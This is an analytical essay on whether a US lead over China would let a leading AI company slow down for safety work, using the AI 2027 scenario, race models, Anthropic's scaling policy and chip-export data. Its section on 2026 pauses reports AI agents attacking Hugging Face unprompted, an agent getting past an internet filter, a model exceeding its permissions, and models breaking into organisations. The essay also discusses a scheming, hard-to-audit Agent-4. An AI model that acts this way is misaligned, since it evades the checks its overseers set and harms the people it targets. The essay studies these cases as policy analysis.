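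Astra still writes out a chain of thought, unlike Agent-4, so the situation in AI 2027 has not arrived. But if reasoning became less readable with each new model, a company that wanted to slow down would have to restart from an older one. OpenBrain restarts from Agent-2, which is about nine months older than the Agent-4 of October. If the last model with trustworthy reasoning were older than Agent-2, OpenBrain would need more time to catch up with its own best system before it could finish the safety work. A company could avoid some of this delay by keeping up a readable model alongside its best one, but it would have to pay for this before it knew it needed to.

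Readable reasoning may not be enough by itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that once AIs surpass people at AI research, companies will need to do more than avoid rewarding reasoning that looks nice. They expect researchers to have developed or at least explored stronger methods by 2027.

### Months or years

Optimists expect safety research to speed up along with everything else. Chen and colleagues support a limited version of this view. They think automated work on well-understood faults may be practical soon, but say their results may not apply to open-ended research that people find hard to check.

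Anthropic has described a procedure similar to what OpenBrain does between November and January. Researchers audit a model during training, and if they see signs of misalignment, they return to an earlier point in the training and try again. They repeat this until the model seems aligned, or change plans if it keeps failing in the same way. If each round took two days, 15 rounds would take a month. This would be fast enough for OpenBrain, but only if the audits could catch a misaligned model that was trying to pass them.

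The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer delay, of ten years, as part of its Plan A. Greenblatt considers Plan A the best plan anyone has written down, although he does not expect it to happen. The decade also gives people time to adapt to enormous economic growth, so it is not an estimate of how long alignment research takes. But people who were confident that three months of safety work would be enough would have much less reason to ask for ten years.

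Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that even ten years would be enough. He expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people are unlikely to accept this. He still sees some value in Plan A, because the extra time might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop the development of superintelligence.

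The 2026 experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because they tested faults that researchers already knew how to measure. They make three months a more believable estimate for the time OpenBrain would spend trying out training methods, but most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone could tell that a method had worked. If working that out took three years, OpenBrain would need a lead of about 16 months even with the merger and the sabotage. That is longer than any gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

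## Whether a leader with a small lead will slow down

A smaller lead would probably have pushed the Oversight Committee towards carrying on rather than slowing down. Formal models of technology races mostly support this, and Anthropic promises in its safety policy to wait only while it has a significant lead. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026 while they were close rivals, but only after accidents and only for weeks, far less than the three months OpenBrain gave up.

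### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

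A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

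s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

When Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can afford complete safety. When Δ is smaller, it can afford only Δ/e.

| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety Δ/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

With a lead of 0.3, enmity of 0.5 and the leader's safety at 0.6, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win. It can expect the same 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) from letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. With enmity of 1, it gets nothing from the leader's success and will take any risk to win. The leader then has to cut its precautions until the rival would lose even if it took none.

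Both teams might prefer a safer race. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can expect 0.1 and the second team 0.05. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the second team would get 0.5. But the second team could then drop its safety to just under 0.95, win the race and expect almost 0.95. The leader can't rely on both teams choosing complete safety unless it can check what the second team is doing.

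In the model, Δ is the lead divided by the delay needed for complete safety, so the same lead in months can give a large or a small Δ. In the reruns, returning to a readable AI model delays OpenBrain by about three and a half months. If that delay were enough for complete safety, a two-month lead would give a Δ of 2 ÷ 3.5 = 0.57 and a two-week lead would give 0.14. At maximum enmity, OpenBrain could then reach 57% safety with the two-month lead and 14% with the two-week lead. If the safety work took 15 months, even the two-month lead would allow only about 13%.

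### When rivals know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about the race. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot and that a team gains relatively little by skipping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity e | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
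|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When teams know every team's capability, even a very capable leader takes large risks if the second team is close. This is why full knowledge is more dangerous than partial knowledge in the last two rows. Full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge in the first row, where enmity is low and capability matters less.

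Wrong information can also be dangerous, because a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety (Trager 2024, *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*). But a country that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

Published estimates of how far China lags behind America could encourage or discourage a slowdown. An American company that believed Axios' July headline about China erasing America's lead would have had less reason to slow down than one that believed CAISI's spring estimate of an eight-month lag.

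### Laggards that cut corners

Armstrong's model suggests that a wider gap is always safer, because it lets the leader take more precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether a wider gap is safer depends on the follower. In its model, two countries gradually learn how a risky technology works. In each round, a country either uses the best version it can build, uses a weaker version it understands better, or waits. A disaster harms both countries, and each would rather lose the race than have a disaster happen.

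A country that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it waits. A country that is only somewhat behind might win by using technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from technology it understands better, so it becomes more careful. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, but only if the countries are very hostile to each other and the follower's weaker technology has a good chance of succeeding. When the countries are less hostile, or the follower is less capable, the risk rises as the follower catches up.

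Whether the follower waits depends roughly on enmity multiplied by the chance that its weaker technology works. If either is close to zero, the follower waits even if the other is high. The leader may also take more risks when it expects the follower to be reckless, because finishing first prevents the follower from causing a disaster.

DeepCent looks like the dangerous kind of follower. In January 2028 it suspects that its AI is misaligned, but the AI is capable enough that DeepCent might still win, and the company carries on. In the model, a little safety research can also backfire, because a partial fix can persuade a country to use an AI it would otherwise have left alone. DeepCent might have hesitated longer if nobody had offered it a quick alignment method.

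These results give some support to keeping DeepCent either very far behind or level with OpenBrain. They don't show that OpenBrain would be safer with no lead, because in the model a country that catches up also understands its technology better. In AI 2027, DeepCent catches up in December without learning how to align its AI.

### What the models leave out

In the models, everyone agrees about the risk. Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows the exact chance that its AI will cause a disaster. OpenBrain's committee has to judge the risk from clues in a memo, and its members disagree about whether Agent-4 is scheming at all. A member who thinks Agent-4 is safe will vote to carry on, whatever the size of the lead.

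Safety may also come in large steps, whereas in Armstrong's model half the precautions give half the safety. If OpenBrain needs three months to find a working alignment method, stopping after six weeks might make its AI hardly any safer. A leader that knows its lead is too short to finish the work has less reason to start.

Neither model accounts for the follower learning from the leader, so both may overstate how much a pause would have hurt the real American companies of 2026.

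A large lead also doesn't guarantee that a leader will use it for safety. Stafford and his co-authors begin with the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but the physicists kept worrying about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but by then Germany had surrendered. The Americans carried out the test even though they had no rival close behind them.

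### Anthropic's lead condition

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this meant pausing if the company couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

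Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the company's promise to delay AI development depend on its competitors' progress. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

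A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In November, Lifland and his colleagues relied on an estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, which would put the company close to this threshold. Anthropic revised the definition in July to require faster overall progress, so a model that only made up for a slowdown from other causes would not qualify.

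The policy doesn't define how many months make a lead significant. The clause doesn't name China, and the competitor could equally be OpenAI. Anthropic makes a second promise, which applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match those competitors' precautions, and delay its own models until it has done so.

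Neither promise would have applied to OpenBrain in October 2027. DeepCent is two months behind, so OpenBrain could hardly claim that no competitor would soon have a similar model. DeepCent also has no convincing safety argument for OpenBrain to match. The policy leaves a company free to carry on in the situation AI 2027's committee has to vote on.

Anthropic's reason is that a careful company can make the world less safe by pausing alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can illustrate this. If a rival takes no precautions, a leader that lets it win has no chance of a good result, even if it bears the rival no ill will. A leader that stays ahead with a safety level of 0.1 has a 10% chance. But any company that thinks its rivals are less careful can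 use this argument, including the one with the weakest protections.

The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the new approach, points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression of a firmer promise.

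In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. In the July version of the policy, it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy doesn't cover. Outsiders can't hold Anthropic to that, but it means that if the company lost its lead, it would no longer be obliged to wait but could still choose to.

### The pauses of 2026

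In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, though nobody had asked them to. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

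The next pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

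A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described a third decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

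| Decision | Trigger or preceding event | Length | Scope | China among the reported reasons | Loss of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning for deployment | No | None visible |
| OpenAI, September | Agent got past an internet filter, or agents probed government sites | No end date | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | No | Anthropic moved ahead, but probably not because of the pause |
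| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its permissions in tests | No new date | One public release | No | Hard to separate from the September pause |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber tests | No | None visible |

As far as outsiders can measure, the August pauses set the companies back very little. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Four days later, the model shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index, at 53 points each. At the usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI would have lost about half a point if it had made no progress for two weeks. The best open-weight models were eight points behind in Epoch AI's May estimate.

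By the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' index with 58 points. Anthropic had released it on 22 September, two days after the incident with the chatbot, so OpenAI's pause can hardly have caused the change. The shelved release probably made it harder for OpenAI to respond.

These companies were about level, yet both took precautions. This seems to contradict Armstrong's model, in which a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions. One reason is probably that much of the harm from an accident fell on the company responsible, through bad publicity and official investigations. In the model, a disaster harms everyone equally, and a team that slows down to avoid one loses its place in the race. The companies also paused in the same month, which made each less likely to fall behind the other.

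None of the pauses tested what a leader does when it might lose to China. The best Chinese models were several months behind, and a pause of two weeks could not have closed the gap. Neither company replaced its best model with a much weaker one, as OpenBrain does. The pauses show that companies will stop some of their work after an accident that everyone can see, but OpenBrain's researchers have only indirect evidence of a problem.

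### Amodei's extra year or two

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it helps to build its successors. His second is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

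He wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly, rather than stop training models. This would give them time to make each model safe and give outside evaluators time to confirm it. Evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. His third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

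Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei also set the condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.

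ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, so a delay of a year or two would be longer than the American lead. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, American companies could delay a critical capability by only six or seven months before China reached it first. For America to stay ahead, China would have to be slowed by about five or six months during a one-year delay, and by about a year and a half during a two-year delay. If following American companies helps China as much as ChinaTalk estimates, losing that help might slow China enough for a one-year delay but not for a two-year one.

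ChinaTalk is more optimistic about milder measures, such as limits on how much compute companies may use or how far they may let AI automate their research. It concludes that these limits would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a company back less than one might expect. This supports Amodei's claim that companies can slow down without losing the lead, though they may not be able to slow down by as much as a year or two.

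The condition about China may also make the race more hostile. China's commerce ministry answered the essay by accusing Amodei of Cold War thinking. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), so a measure that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. A lead of 0.1 with enmity of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.25, as does a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.8.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei hasn't fully supported his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead refers to, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. If the United States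 would lose control of such an AI, it has less to gain from winning and more reason to slow down.

### Support and opposition

Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with Amodei, and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that the plan need not endanger the Western lead, because two American companies dominate the field and China is too far behind.

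President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, the size of the lead hardly matters, because winning is all that counts and any slowdown puts it at risk. This view also implies very high enmity, which in Armstrong's model means that even a comfortable lead produces less safety. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI.

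Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed for a different reason. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in August. Such a delay works for problems that a company can find and fix within weeks, but a company that needed many months would have to let its competitors pass.

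At the end of November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. He argues that how large the risk is depends on what developers and societies choose. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

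Lifland disagrees about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

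Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from the same lead. Amodei hopes the necessary work will roughly fit within it, while Lifland is sure it won't, and so doesn't see protecting the lead as a reason to delay a pause. A company that expects to run out of time anyway has little to lose by stopping early, provided stopping makes an agreement more likely.

### American rivals

A company's lead over China matters little if an American competitor is right behind it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, so by the autumn of 2027 China's DeepCent is its closest competitor. In the real world in 2026, the leading company's closest competitors were American, and Chinese developers were months behind. Epoch AI found that the top place among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

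Frequent changes at the top of the rankings make Anthropic's lead condition hard to meet. The company would need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, and it could not have had that evidence in most months of that period. Public rankings may make companies look closer than they are, since one may have a much better model that it hasn't released. But neither that company nor its competitors would know what the others hadn't released.

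*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that more competitors mean more risk, at least when the teams know each other's capabilities. With μ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

An American company may mind losing to another American company less than losing to China, so enmity between domestic rivals may be lower. Suppose a domestic rival is only 0.05 behind but enmity is 0.1. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.5. Against a foreign rival 0.3 behind, with enmity of 1, it can maintain only 0.3. A close race between companies that trust each other could therefore be safer than a race between hostile countries in which the leader is further ahead. But commercial competition raises enmity between companies, since the one in second place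 can lose customers, staff and investors.

Amodei hopes companies can agree on common limits, and that embedded evaluators will let each company see that the others are keeping to them. He concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, which Trump was not offering in September. OpenBrain does not need such an agreement because the President merges its competitors into it.

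thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether a careful company needs to be first at all. Anthropic says it tries to make its rivals adopt better practices by setting an example, and that it has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The blogger replies that a company can set an example from second place too, and that Anthropic's own race for superintelligence encourages the others to race. If he is right, an American company loses less by slowing down than it thinks. But this applies only to a rival that copies good practices, and DeepCent shows little sign of doing that.

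### The 6–4 vote with a smaller lead

The committee's choice depends on the danger from Agent-4 as well as on the lead. Let p be the chance that Agent-4 or its successor takes over if OpenBrain carries on, and w the chance that OpenBrain still finishes first after slowing down. Suppose a committee member counts an American success as 1 and a takeover by AI as 0. The member also thinks that a slowdown followed by an American win would turn out well 80% of the time, and counts a DeepCent win as 0.1 because DeepCent is careless. Then:

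value of carrying on = 1 − p

value of slowing down = 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w)

These figures are only illustrative, and carrying on is assumed to win the race. They give the following results:

| Chance that Agent-4 takes over | Chance of still finishing first that would justify slowing down |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 50% | More than 57% |
| 65% | More than 36% |
| 80% | More than 14% |

With a two-month lead, OpenBrain can finish first if the merger and the sabotage both work, so someone who thinks Agent-4 has a 50% chance of taking over could reasonably vote to slow down. With a two-week lead, OpenBrain loses in the reruns even if both work, unless DeepCent is much slower than expected. The same person should then vote to carry on, and only someone nearly convinced that Agent-4 is hostile would still want to stop.

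This result can change depending on how much the member values a DeepCent win. Suppose the member thinks that DeepCent might well build a safe AI and that life under Chinese leadership would be tolerable, and so values a DeepCent win at 0.5. If there is an even chance that Agent-4 takes over, slowing down is better even if OpenBrain will almost certainly lose. A member who is sure that DeepCent's AI would kill everyone has a reason to keep going, but only if Agent-4 is less dangerous than DeepCent's AI.

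A tie would also make continuing to race a little less attractive to OpenBrain, because it could no longer be sure of winning even at full speed. It might make both governments more willing to talk. But OpenBrain would still have twice DeepCent's compute, so its executives would probably expect to pull ahead.

In AI 2027, only two votes separate the endings, even with a two-month lead. The main argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is close behind, and that argument would be much harder to answer if the lead were two weeks. To win the vote anyway, the safety researchers would probably need evidence like the contradictory answers from old copies of Agent-4, which OpenBrain gets only after it has slowed down.

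## Widening the lead: chips, security and merged compute

A committee that feared losing to DeepCent would find it easier to slow down if OpenBrain were further ahead. The United States could lengthen its lead by keeping chips from China or by pooling the computing power of American companies. It could also protect its existing lead by preventing the theft of model weights. Export controls take years to have their full effect, while pooling computing power could in principle change the balance within weeks.

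### Why chips favour the United States

The AI Futures Project wrote *Why America Wins*, a follow-up to AI 2027, for readers who thought the scenario underrated China. The best AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones, and export controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for them. American companies were therefore buying roughly 6.4 times as much computing power (4 × 1.6).

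The fivefold advantage shrinks when one compares single projects. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced chips, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China puts two thirds of its chips into one national project by 2027, giving it 10% of the world total. America's chips stay divided among companies, and the leading one has 15–20%. The leading American project therefore has only one and a half to two times the Chinese project's compute, so the AI Futures Project expects a lead of months rather than years.

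China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, but the post gives three reasons why talent will not make up for chips. Ideas leak between companies, so nobody stays far ahead on algorithms. The United States recruits from the whole world and is probably slightly ahead anyway. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the project's model, a thousand times more researchers, all as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times faster. The post concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage "barely even registers".

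This last step goes too far. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If they all help equally, each one speeds up research by about 38%, so four times as many good researchers, or two doublings, would nearly double the speed. That could outweigh a twofold advantage in compute. The argument is stronger for the months that matter most in the story, when AIs do nearly all the research and need chips to run.

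The argument also depends on when AIs start to speed up AI research dramatically. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy them. If American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, the AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covers equipment might delay this until the late 2030s. If the speedup starts only in the 2030s, the project agrees that China will be in a strong position, since it also has more electricity.

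### Chinese compute in 2026

Newer data favour the United States a little more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of seven to one instead of five to one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes that it will rise to 15% by 2031.

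Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and reporting on China's grey market to estimate that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all Chinese compute but only 3% of the world's. Even if the customs data behind the 10% figure for China's share left out every smuggled chip, the true share would be only about 13%.

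Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so China can use a larger share of the world's compute than it has inside its borders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

China's own factories cannot soon replace these sources. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output equals 880,000 H100s in computing power, while Nvidia's equals 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei is using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and if it had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

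| Subject | *Why America Wins* | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of AI compute | 75% | 72% |
| Chinese share | 15% | 10–11%, not counting chips rented abroad |
| Huawei's best chip | Almost as good as an H100 | About half the arithmetic speed of an H100 |
| Large-scale Chinese chip production | Early 2030s at the soonest | On optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 is 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028 |
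| Chinese pooling | Two thirds of national compute in one project by 2027 | Companies still compete with each other |

The last row comes from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China. He says AI companies there compete far more than they coordinate, though the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. Their data centres are small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is 7% of the largest American site and about 4% of China's total. At a conference in Beijing in January, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper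 Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%.

If China did pool two thirds of a 10% share, DeepCent would have just under 7% of the world's compute, which is a third of OpenBrain's 20% instead of half. By the rule used in the reruns, DeepCent would move at about 63% of OpenBrain's original speed instead of 75%. OpenBrain would then need a lead of about two weeks instead of a month with the merger and the sabotage, and almost three months instead of almost four without them.

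### The H200 and rented chips

The United States nearly gave away part of this advantage. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which does about as much arithmetic as an H100 but has more memory. From January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, considered applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half of what American customers received.

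By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved chips have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

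Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the head of BIS told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal". Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of this generation of chips in one quarter. In November it stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China had also restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. These figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. But if Beijing let in 600,000 H200s, Chinese compute would grow by about 30% from its level at the end of 2025.

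Rented chips probably matter more. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. The rule can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might cut Nvidia's sales by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). By comparison, Nvidia's sales of H200-generation chips to China in the autumn quarter came to less than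 $10 billion at an annual rate.

The rule could still fail in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and it supported a bill that would have extended its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS now appears to claim this authority without the bill.

### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

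Anthropic wants to use such controls to make the American lead much longer. Its May 2026 essay describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and militaries.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead still growing. When American companies release a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and the United States has more leverage when it negotiates with Beijing. In the second scenario, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap data centres and models to much of the world.

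Anthropic recommends that the American government stop chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to punish large-scale distillation and help American companies detect it, and to promote exports of American AI so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems. The measures on chips and distillation support each other, because a company needs a certain amount of compute to learn from a rival's outputs. Anthropic cites a study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China if Washington strengthened its controls.

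Anthropic also argues in the essay that a close race would weaken safety, because companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. As evidence that safety practices differ between the two countries, it points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It adds that in CAISI tests using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 8% for American models.

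Anthropic describes a gap of a few months as "neck-and-neck", though that is longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead. In the reruns, a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow roughly 14 to 30 months of safety work, even without the merger or the sabotage. But the essay does not propose using the lead for safety work. In its good scenario the lead keeps growing, which would be very unlikely if American companies were slowing down.

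### Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions seven of the essay's assumptions, beginning with its dates. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the company now says 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that transformative AI is two years away. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, he argues, the benefits of chip controls shrink and their long-term drawbacks matter more, because China has time to build its own supply chain. The AI Futures Project concedes something similar about the 2030s.

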